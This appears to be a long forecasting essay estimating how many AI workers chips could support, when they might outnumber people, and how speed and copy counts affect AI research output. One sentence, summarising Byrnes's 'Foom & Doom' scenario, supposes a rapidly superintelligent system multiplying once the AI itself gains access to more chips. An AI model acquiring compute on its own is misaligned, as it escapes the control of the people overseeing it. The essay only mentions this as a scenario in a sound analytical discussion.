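The same chips support forty times as many workers in the first row as in the last. An agent deep in a long project is closer to the last row, though the chips would support more such agents than the table shows if the server could reuse text it had already processed. The figure of 290 million is therefore reasonable for jobs of moderate length but probably too high for the long projects that forecasters most want AI to take over.

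### When AI workers would outnumber people

If the number of workers grows by the same factor every year, the wait is:

years = ln(target ÷ workers now) ÷ ln(growth factor)

Starting from 290 million at the end of 2025, with Dean's growth of 2.25-fold a year, the number of AI workers passes 8 billion after:

ln(8,000 ÷ 290) ÷ ln(2.25) = 3.32 ÷ 0.81 = 4.1 years

That is early 2030. The table gives the dates for all three starting points, and for smaller groups than the whole population.

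| Workers at the end of 2025 | 1 billion knowledge workers | 3.5 billion workers | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 million | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| 120 million | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| 15 million | Early 2031 | Autumn 2032 | Autumn 2033 |

The highest starting point is twenty times the lowest, but growth is so fast that the dates in the last column are less than four years apart. The dates therefore depend more on whether that growth continues than on the starting point.

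These dates assume that every chip runs AI workers, that each worker needs as much computation as it does now, and that supply grows smoothly. Each row of the next table starts from 290 million and changes one of these assumptions, except for one row that combines two changes.

| Change | AI workers pass 8 billion |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2030 |
| Half the chips do research and training | End of 2030 |
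| Hardware for agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year | Early 2028 |
| Each task takes a third as much computation every year | Autumn 2027 |
| Each task takes ten times as much computation, once | End of 2032 |
| Threefold yearly savings, and threefold heavier use per task | Early 2030 |
| No new chips for one year | Early 2031 |
| Wafer shortage slows chip production after 2027 | Autumn 2030 |
| Chip production stops growing after 2026, but chips keep improving | Early 2033 |

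Greater efficiency brings the date forward the most. A threefold yearly saving, about what Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms, brings it forward by more than two years. Milkweed assumed that the cost of inference would fall tenfold each year and concluded that the world's chips could do the work of 1 per cent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 per cent in 2026 and all of them in 2027.

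But users have tended to use such savings to run models that think for longer. If use per task rises as fast as efficiency, the two cancel out and the date depends on chips alone. If use per task outgrew efficiency by a factor of 2.25 each year, it would absorb all the new chips as well, and the number of workers would stop growing.

A temporary supply shock would do less damage than a permanent slowdown. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could halt most new chip production, but existing chips would keep running for years, and a year without new chips would delay the date by only a year. If manufacturers never made more chips per year than they did in 2026, and each year's chips were 35 per cent better than the last, the delay would be three years.

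Reaching 8 billion AI workers by early 2030 would take about 550 million H100-equivalents at 15 workers each, 27 times the stock at the end of 2025. At 550 watts each, Dean's forecast for 2027, they would draw 300 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US generating capacity, though more efficient chips would reduce that. About 300 million of the H100-equivalents would have to come into use in the final year. If the cost of each falls to Dean's figure of $15,000 in 2027 and keeps falling at the usual rate, the final year's purchases would cost about $2.7 trillion, nearly three times the rate of spending in 2026.

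## How the answer changes with the design of the AI

All these counts depend on AI workers being built like today's language models, whose copies can share one set of weights. A different design could mean far fewer AI workers on the same chips, or more expensive ones, though a few researchers expect a design that needs so little computing power that an AI worker could run on a home computer.

### Copying a trained skill

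A trained model is a file. If it has 50 billion parameters of one byte each, the file is 50 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link transfers it in 40 seconds. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 13 minutes. The new copy has all the skills of the old one as soon as it has hardware to run on.

Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that people "take decades to build" and have to be trained one by one. A company could instead train one digital lawyer and make a billion copies. Hanson was describing emulated brains, but the point holds for any AI stored as data, because once one has been trained, doubling the number of AI workers takes only more hardware.

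The hardware for running an AI is cheap per copy only if the copies can share it efficiently. Language models share hardware through batching, which requires every copy in a batch to use the same weights. An AI whose copies each had different weights would be just as easy to copy but much more expensive to run in large numbers.

### When each copy learns for itself

Today's language models normally keep their weights fixed while they work, so a copy stores what it learns during a job in its text and loses it when the software deletes that text. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines similar workers called spurs, which are copies made at the start of a workday and usually ended by its close. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. That loss matters in many jobs because workers gradually learn about their customers,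 tools and suppliers, as Hanson noted in a comment on Econlib (2016).

An AI that learned on the job by changing its own weights would keep what it learned. But after its first day at work, its weights would differ from those of every other copy.

This example again uses the 50-gigabyte model, running on H100s that rent for $2 an hour. An H100 takes 15 milliseconds to read the weights. If 100 copies share the weights, one reading produces 100 tokens, one for each copy. Producing those tokens takes 100 readings, or 5 terabytes, if each copy has its own weights. One set of weights fills most of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so separate weights also require 100 chips instead of one. The table leaves out the copies' caches.

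| Arrangement for 100 copies | Data read for each round of tokens | H100s | Tokens a second for each copy | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set of weights | 50 GB | 1 | 67 | $0.08 |
| Shared weights and small personal add-ons | 70 GB | 1 | 48 | $0.12 |
| 100 separate sets | 5,000 GB | 100 | 67 | $8.30 |

Giving each copy its own weights makes copies a hundred times as expensive but no slower. A chip with enough memory for all 100 sets of weights wouldn't avoid this expense unless it also had more bandwidth. At the H100's bandwidth, reading all 100 sets would take 1.5 seconds, so each copy would write one token every 1.5 seconds.

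A real service would lose less throughput, because batching saves less in practice than in the ideal case. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in autumn 2025 come to about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. With one 50-gigabyte copy on each chip, that rate would fall to 67, and the estimated number of digital workers would fall from 7 million to about 1 million.

The loss would be greater if GPT-5 has many more weights than it uses for each token. A terabyte of weights would fill 13 chips, so OpenAI's inference hardware could hold only about 37,000 separate copies. Even if each copy generated 200 tokens a second, together they would do the work of about 240,000 people.

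### Ways to keep sharing

The personal add-ons in the table use a method called low-rank adaptation. The main weights stay fixed, and each copy learns a small correction to them, stored as two thin grids of numbers that the software multiplies together. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million numbers. Thin grids of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 have 262,000 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. At that ratio, each copy of the 50-gigabyte model needs an add-on of 0.2 gigabytes.

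A small add-on can change the model in only a limited number of ways. That may be enough for the model to learn a customer's procedures but not a new profession. Larger add-ons, with grids 256 numbers wide, could hold more, but 100 of them would take up over 300 gigabytes, six times as much as the model.

Copies can also write down what they learn, without changing their weights. If 100 copies all start with the same 100,000-token handbook, the server can process it once and let them share the resulting cache. If each copy has a different handbook, the server needs a separate cache for each one, which takes far more computation and memory.

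Coding agents already rely heavily on text of this kind. In the records that Zhu and colleagues collected, most of what the models read was earlier text from the same job. This is good evidence that an agent can get through one job using written records, but much weaker evidence that notes can replace months of practice, since people often can't perform a skill after reading a description of it.

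A third remedy is to merge what the copies learn. The developer collects their experience, trains one new set of weights on it and gives those weights to every copy. Batching then works again because all the copies share the same weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so training on the most useful 1 per cent of the fleet's tokens adds about 3 per cent to its arithmetic.

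Merging what the copies learn into one model would let every copy benefit from the experience of millions of others. But lessons from different jobs can conflict, new training can damage old skills, and some customers won't let a developer train on their confidential work. Leading developers already replace their models every few months, so merging on that schedule would fit their existing practice. Merging every night would leave little time to test each new version.

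### Private working memory

A copy's cache affects costs in much the same way as private weights. Mistral Large 2 has about 246 gigabytes of weights at two bytes per weight, and Epoch AI calculated that its cache for 100,000 tokens takes 36 gigabytes. If 100 copies each have a cache of that size, the caches total 3.6 terabytes. Sharing the weights then cuts the data read per token by a factor of about seven, instead of the nearly a hundred possible with very small caches.

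An AI that kept years of experience in this form would lose almost all the benefit of sharing. At the same rate, a memory of 10 million tokens would take up 3.6 terabytes per copy, enough to fill the memory of 45 H100s. Engineers can reduce this by compressing the cache, as DeepSeek does, or by keeping old material in cheaper storage and fetching only what the copy needs. The fortyfold drop in output in Epoch AI's simulation of Kimi K2.6 suggests that long contexts still require a lot of computing resources in practice, although part of that drop came from processing new text.

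### AI modelled on the brain

A brain-like AI would use the brain's methods of learning without imitating each of its cells. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a human-level AI of this kind, meaning one that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75 per cent chance that, about three years after people learn how to build such an AI, one gaming computer from January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip could run it at human speed.

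Byrnes starts with the brain's 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes that each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second and that handling a signal takes one FLOP:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

The RTX 4090 can do about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. Byrnes considers 10^14 a very cautious upper limit, because using the brain's methods directly should take much less arithmetic than simulating the neurons that carry them out. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock ticks, but it needs orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He suggests using the brain's methods directly might reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 100, but he doesn't justify the number.

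A later addition to the post gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that generally ran at 3 megahertz. An exact imitation of the console struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster, while less exact versions ran well on 25-megahertz machines.

Byrnes also argues that the brain needs little memory. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model, and that this knowledge would compress to 10^10 bits, or about 1 gigabyte. The whole cortex would then hold roughly 10 gigabytes, which the RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second.

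Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. That limit exceeds the RTX 4090's own 24 gigabytes of memory. But Byrnes thinks that people don't use most of what they know at any given moment, so a computer might be able to keep much of it in slower storage. He stands by his original odds.

When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AI that matches people, 3,000 times his upper limit. He suspects they were imagining a less capable AI that makes up for poor methods with a huge model.

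The researcher Jacob Cannell argues that training such an AI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly for their memory. Byrnes understands Cannell's objection to be that the brain's memories may be compressible, but using them in compressed form would take much more arithmetic. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 stores knowledge compactly and still seems to use only about a tenth as much arithmetic per thought as the relevant part of the brain. This reply relies on a loose comparison between one training step of GPT-3 and a human thought lasting 0.3 seconds.

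A different objection, from a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is that a graphics chip might manage far less than 10^14 useful operations a second on a brain-like program. Graphics chips reach their peak rates by multiplying full grids of numbers, but only a small fraction of the brain's synapses are active at any moment.

Hardware that stores data where it does the arithmetic, as the brain does, might avoid this problem and would also help with memory bandwidth. According to a comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*, a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, but its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge. The commenter thought practical brain-like hardware was still about a decade away.

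Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that makes the brain efficient and have to compensate with far more computation. He also says he may be wrong about memory, in which case an AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. At 100 terabytes, a single copy would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

If Byrnes is right, one H100 has enough bandwidth for about three copies and enough arithmetic for ten. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 60 million to 200 million brain-like workers around the clock, which is close to the earlier estimates for language models. If the Metaculus figure is right, each copy would need 300 H100s, and the same hardware could run only about 67,000 copies.

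A brain-like AI might also need much less training. Byrnes points out that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. If the same ratio held for AI, the hardware that trained it in a year could run only about 20 copies afterwards, whereas Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, expected several hundred million.

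The developer could still copy the trained AI onto other people's chips. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario in which a small team's system, a "brain in a box in a basement" running on very little hardware, goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. There would be few copies of such an AI at first, but the number could grow very quickly if its owner, or the AI itself, gained access to more chips.

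### Emulating a particular brain

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a specific person's brain in fine detail, record its cells and connections, and run a model of them on a computer. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares this to the software that lets a new computer run old programs without anyone understanding how those programs work. Emulation would require cheap computers, detailed scans and accurate models of every type of brain cell.

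None of these is good enough yet. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls emulating a human brain within our lifetime a "monumental task" and estimates that only a few hundred researchers are working on it.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation shows how much the hardware needed depends on the level of detail required. The table converts three of their estimates for emulation at human speed into numbers of H100s.

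| What the emulation has to model | FLOP/s | H100s for one person | People on 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10^18 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Electrical activity throughout each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million | 2 |
| Chemical processes inside the cells as well | 10^25 | 10 billion | None |

Nobody knows which level would be enough. Carlsmith's report gives a less than 10 per cent chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. That estimate covers any software that performs as well as a brain, but an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own workings.

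Memory could be the tighter limit at the simplest level of brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that describing each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses takes about 100 bits, or roughly 2 petabytes in total. That would fill the memory of 25,000 H100s, so 20 million H100s could hold emulations of only 800 people.

Those chips could read the entire brain in 24 milliseconds. If the software updated every synapse once per simulated millisecond, the emulation would run 24 times slower than a human brain. If it read a synapse only when a signal arrived, about once a second on average, the same bandwidth might allow up to 40 times human speed. In practice, scattered reads are slower than reading memory in order, and the chips would also have to exchange signals.

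Emulations of the same person would start out identical, but their connections would change as they learned. They would therefore face the same difficulty with sharing as language models that change their own weights.

### Why Hanson expects fast emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulated person, or em, is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth to a million times human speed. The brain's neurons all work at the same time, so an operator can split the emulation across many processors. With twice as many processors, each handles half as many neurons and finishes in half the time. Renting twice the hardware for half as long costs the same, so a day's worth of thinking costs about the same at any speed in that range.

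Running each copy of a language model at top speed on ordinary chips means giving up most of the savings from batching. An em with its own connections gets no benefit from batching, so running it faster sacrifices less.

In the chapter *Scales* of his book, Hanson estimates where the proportional range ends by comparing neurons with circuits, much as Bostrom does. Signals in circuit boards travel 1 million to 300 million times faster than nerve signals, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times faster than a neuron reacts. But Hanson also allows for the number of steps a circuit needs. If working out whether a neuron fires takes 10,000 switching cycles, an em could run a million times as fast as a person. Hanson adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using.

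The rule also assumes that the overhead of communication between processors stays low. When each processor simulates a smaller region of the brain, a larger share of that region's connections lead to neurons on other processors, so doubling the speed more than doubles the traffic between them. Running each processor at a higher clock speed instead would use disproportionately more power.

The cost of memory limits how slowly an em can usefully run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an em's speed halves its computing cost but not the cost of storing its brain. Once storage is the main expense, slowing down further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed was a ten-billionth of human speed. An em running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

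### A thousand times human speed

The first ems would run at about human speed, but Hanson expects most to become much faster soon afterwards. *Variations*, another chapter of the book, puts the typical speed at about 1,000 times human speed, with a range of 250 to 4,000 times.

If thinking costs the same at any speed, the choice of speed depends mainly on how ems work with each other and how quickly their world changes. Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences 83 years in that month, long enough for a full career before its job changes. A slower em's skills would go out of date partway through its career.

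Communication delays make much higher speeds less practical. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed would take a tenth of a millisecond. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so ems at this speed can talk naturally across a city. Faster ems would have to live closer together to do the same, and Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly as em cities grow.

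Brain emulations (ems) could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, according to Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015). He estimates the size of em communities from a historical pattern. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, farmers lived in villages of 500 to 2,000, and modern people live in cities of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, so an em community would have about a trillion members. *A City Is A Village Of Villages* gives a range of 10 billion to 100 trillion for this next size.

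This is very weak evidence, because the pattern has only a few data points and doesn't involve hardware. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed would need 10^30 FLOP/s, or 50 million times the AI hardware sold by the end of 2025. Reaching that would take a little over two years if the amount of hardware doubled every month, or 22 years at Dean's growth rate of 2.25-fold a year.

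Energy is another obstacle. A brain uses 20 watts, so a trillion equally efficient ems running at 1,000 times human speed would use 20,000 terawatts, about a thousand times the world's present energy use. Hanson expects ems to use much less than this by running on reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. By contrast, Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain's wiring is already within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its layout. It also argues that reversible signalling in electronic wires would require superconductors, and that these are impractical for the foreseeable future.

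### What critics reply

In his review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson supports it partly with the example of a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took no more than ten times as long, the printer could copy itself within five weeks. Caplan answers that real factories face hundreds of bottlenecks, including planning rules, natural resources and any essential task that ems do badly and slow humans have to finish. Hanson also argues that past economic eras each grew much faster than the one before, but Caplan considers this no evidence at all.

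Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate. If they did, the economy would double roughly every seven and a half years, and an em running at only 11 times human speed could fit 83 years of experience into that time. Hanson's estimate of typical em speed therefore depends partly on his growth forecast.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander liked Hanson's book but doubts that anyone can predict a future society in such detail. In *Book Review* (2016), he checks one of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting, a list of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900, and judges only eight even somewhat correct. Hanson claims only that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent overall.

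Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, which now looks doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5 has already beaten human experts at designing small AI experiments, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Before the first em exists, language models may do most of the work that Hanson imagined ems doing.

The table compares the designs on one H100 chip. The figures for brain-like AI and emulation are theoretical, because nobody has built either.

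| Design | Speed of one copy | Copies per chip | Need for special hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with shared weights | About 6–18 times human on ordinary chips, up to 90 on wafers | About 5 for GPT-5 at 100 tokens a second | Only for the highest speeds |
| Shared weights with small add-ons | Somewhat slower | Nearly as many | None |
| Separate weights for each copy | About the same as with shared weights | 1 for a 50 GB model, 1 per 13 chips for a 1 TB model | More memory and bandwidth would help |
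| Large private working memory | Slower if copies share a chip | Falls roughly in proportion to memory size | More memory and bandwidth would help |
| Brain-like AI, Byrnes's estimate | Human speed | 3–10 | None |
| Brain-like AI, Metaculus estimate | Human speed | 1 per 300 chips | Large clusters |
| Emulation on today's chips | From 24 times slower than human to 40 times faster, at the simplest level | 1 per 25,000 chips at best | Very large clusters |
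| Hanson's typical em | About 1,000 times human | No comparable figure | Fast, highly parallel and energy-efficient hardware |

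## What extra speed and extra copies add to output

A million copies of an AI system can translate a million documents at once, because no translation depends on another. Extra copies usually add less when the task is designing a better AI system. Researchers who share a problem repeat each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time agreeing on what to do next, so a team ten times as large usually achieves less than ten times as much.

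### Why output lags behind numbers

Economists often summarise this loss in a single number, λ (lambda):

output = workers^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much. Any λ below 1 means there is a parallelisation penalty. For example, if λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many workers produce only ten times as much, because 100^0.5 is 10.

One reason extra copies can add little to research output is that they may duplicate each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with manufacturing. A second factory identical to the first doubles the supply of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can use a new algorithm once one team has found it. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*,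 a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, imagines 1,000 AI research groups producing only 20 distinct insights, each found 50 times.

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If the ten are copies that overlook the same things, all ten will miss it nearly 20 per cent of the time. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied than human ones eventually, but considers today's lack of variety a severe limitation.

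Copies should be easier to coordinate than people, though, because a new copy can use the others' code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell thinks this could allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

The benefit of extra tokens also depends on how a developer divides the work. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, gave AI agents 40 software problems. In some runs the agents started on the solution at once, while in others they first spent part of the same token allowance on a plan. The direct approach solved 59.6 per cent of the problems whether the allowance was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. Planning first solved fewer at both allowances when the planner couldn't see the problem description. In a further set of runs, where the planner could see it, planning first solved 82.5 per cent with the larger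 allowance, about 30 percentage points more than the direct approach, but about 10 points less than the direct approach with the smaller one. Most of the problems came from one software project, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other work.

### How large is the penalty?

Published guesses for λ in AI research range from about 0.3 to 1.4, and none comes from an experiment that varied the number of researchers. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* used 0.4, which was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and recalled that it came from studies of software engineering.

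The highest figure, 1.40, comes from Chan and colleagues, who average estimates for three areas of AI research from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). It implies no penalty, since twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues use it in a standard model of research:

growth rate of software quality ∝ researchers^λ ÷ quality^β

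The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and it averages 1.01. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more or better researchers, so the growth rate of software quality rises with quality^(1.40 − 1.01), or quality^0.39. Each doubling of quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and work that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks.

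This calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden arrival of a huge automated workforce. Going from thousands of researchers to the millions that Chan and colleagues expect would be roughly a thousandfold increase. If λ were 1.40, that increase would make progress 16,000 times as fast, and a year's worth would take 33 minutes. This is implausible, so the estimate can't hold for an increase that large.

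Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses helpful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring gains only at large scale. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in question here. Taken literally, the models also imply that infinite labour brings infinite progress in a finite time.

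Steady growth also gives little information about λ on its own. If the workforce and software quality each grow at a constant rate, the model requires only that λ times the workforce growth rate equals β times the software growth rate, so halving both λ and β would fit the same history equally well. With λ at 0.70 and β at about 0.5, progress would still accelerate, but would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

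### A ceiling on useful researchers

With any positive λ, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

AI research has the same problem, because extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but shorten each one only up to a point. The company also can't get around this by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all would take far more space than the visible universe contains.

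Trammell therefore adds a second limit to the standard model. In his model, useful research labour depends on the number of researchers or on "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. Parallelization technology is his term for the tools that let researchers divide work and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once.

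If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard model still holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, though later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it keep rising.

Trammell doesn't claim to know which is true, but he still thinks automated research will probably bring a technological explosion. He proposes giving the same task, such as making a small language model train faster, to larger and larger groups of agents for the same length of time. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start repeating each other's work, and how much better coordination software raises that limit.

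### One fast worker or ten ordinary ones

A researcher who works ten times as fast doesn't need to divide the work or explain it to colleagues. If λ is 0.5, ten ordinary researchers achieve only 3.2 times as much as one, while the fast researcher achieves ten times as much, provided nothing else holds up the work.

The fast worker can also learn between steps. Ten people who each run an experiment at the same time get ten results, but none of them can use the others' results to design their own experiment. One person who runs ten experiments in a row can use the earlier results to design each new one. In their test of experimental judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn similarly distinguish a longer run, which allows more rounds of learning, from a larger cluster of chips, which only allows more experiments in each round.

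Running copies faster uses hardware less efficiently, however. By Steinhardt's rule, making copies ten times as fast on the same chips cuts their total token output by a factor of 3.2, which leaves about 1/32 as many copies. Research output is then multiplied by 10 × (1/32)^λ.

| λ | Research output after making copies ten times faster on the same chips |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much |
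| 0.67 | About the same |
| 1 | 0.3 times as much |

A developer should therefore prefer fewer, faster copies if λ is below about two thirds, and more copies if it is above. This calculation assumes that the copies spend all their time thinking. By Amdahl's law, a copy that mostly waits for experiments gains little from thinking faster.

### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing.

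| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading company that has hired quickly | The world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

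AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work for a year at 50 times human speed, partly because they work around the clock. SlowCorp has only one week, which represents researchers who are 50 times slower than NormalCorp's.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of its year. If so, he argues, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least a similar factor, and his best guess is 20. The comparison already allows for a harsh parallelisation penalty, because SlowCorp has only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. The two steps are equal if λ is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one.

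The argument works best against someone who thinks that slower researchers would cripple a company but faster ones would barely help. That person has to explain why human speed happens to be the point above which extra speed makes little difference. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do. They could argue that faster researchers would barely help them, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp does outperform SlowCorp.

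One possible explanation is that companies have adapted to the mix of people and chips they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher and too little time for a normal training run. One commenter expects it to collapse if it uses today's methods, but to do much better in a world where research had always been done under these conditions. If so, SlowCorp would fail partly because it hadn't adapted, and inferring AutomatedCorp's gains from SlowCorp's losses would exaggerate them.

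In Greenblatt's example, a wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much grows little more, because land then limits the harvest. He doubts that AI research is like this, since its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it. A critic replies that the number of experiments near the size of the best models didn't grow as fast, because those models grew too.

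The thought experiment makes it harder to assume that speed is useless, but its factors of 10 and 20 are guesses about imaginary companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also reports guesses, from researchers who said that abundant AI labour might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast and stressed how uncertain they were.

### When experiments run short of chips

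Extra researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a formula that economists use when one input can only partly replace another:

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ (rho) means that a shortage of one input limits what the other can do. With ρ at −0.2 and computing fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output can never exceed (½)^(−5) = 32 times its starting level. Forethought puts the limit at about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs.

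| Increase in workers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.40 | Fixed computing, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 3.2 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 10 | 630 | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 32 | 16,000 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 250 | 1,000 | 250 million | 24 |

For a hundredfold increase, the formula with fixed computing gives about the same result as λ = 0.4. The results diverge only for much larger increases, which no company has tried. Epoch AI has said it knows of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both inputs. If ρ were −1, for example, output could at most double.

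Ho and Whitfill also consider the case where computing accounts for about two thirds of the growth in research input. Their estimated return to labour then falls by about two thirds, which makes it too low for automated research to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The same adjustment would lower Chan and colleagues' λ from 1.40 to about 0.47.

The main dispute is over how much computing power an experiment needs. If researchers can learn what works by testing small models, they can run more experiments on the same chips as software improves. Researchers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But many ideas that improve small models don't work in large ones, and one commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, a weak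 language model from 2019. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If so, they say, the limited data suggest that automated research could not set off an explosion through software alone.

A company could also aim for a smaller model. Greenblatt and Lifland's critics and defenders discuss an AutomatedCorp that makes its final training run 1,000 times smaller so that its experiments can be close to full scale. One of them estimates that this would sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The smaller run would be worthwhile if research at that scale went fast enough to make up the loss.

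Better judgement gets more results from the same chips. In experiments like those in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, replacing the best human experts with Claude Opus 5.5 would help as much as using a chip 2.3 times as fast. The leading models' efficiency with chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured without regard to chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the models' speed at reaching good answers may be improving faster than their ability to find new ones.

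### What large fleets have produced so far

Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at the same time but has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. If it employed 3,000 researchers and each agent did the work of one more, its research workforce would be 11 times as large, and progress would be 2.6 times as fast even with a λ of 0.4. So either the penalty for adding parallel workers is harsher than that, or an agent contributes much less than a researcher.

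The second explanation is more likely, because people still direct most of the work closely. Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, show that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code by May 2026. But in August AI completed only 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with high-level supervision or less. That share was 1 per cent in March, so the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence about what many AI copies could do with little direction.

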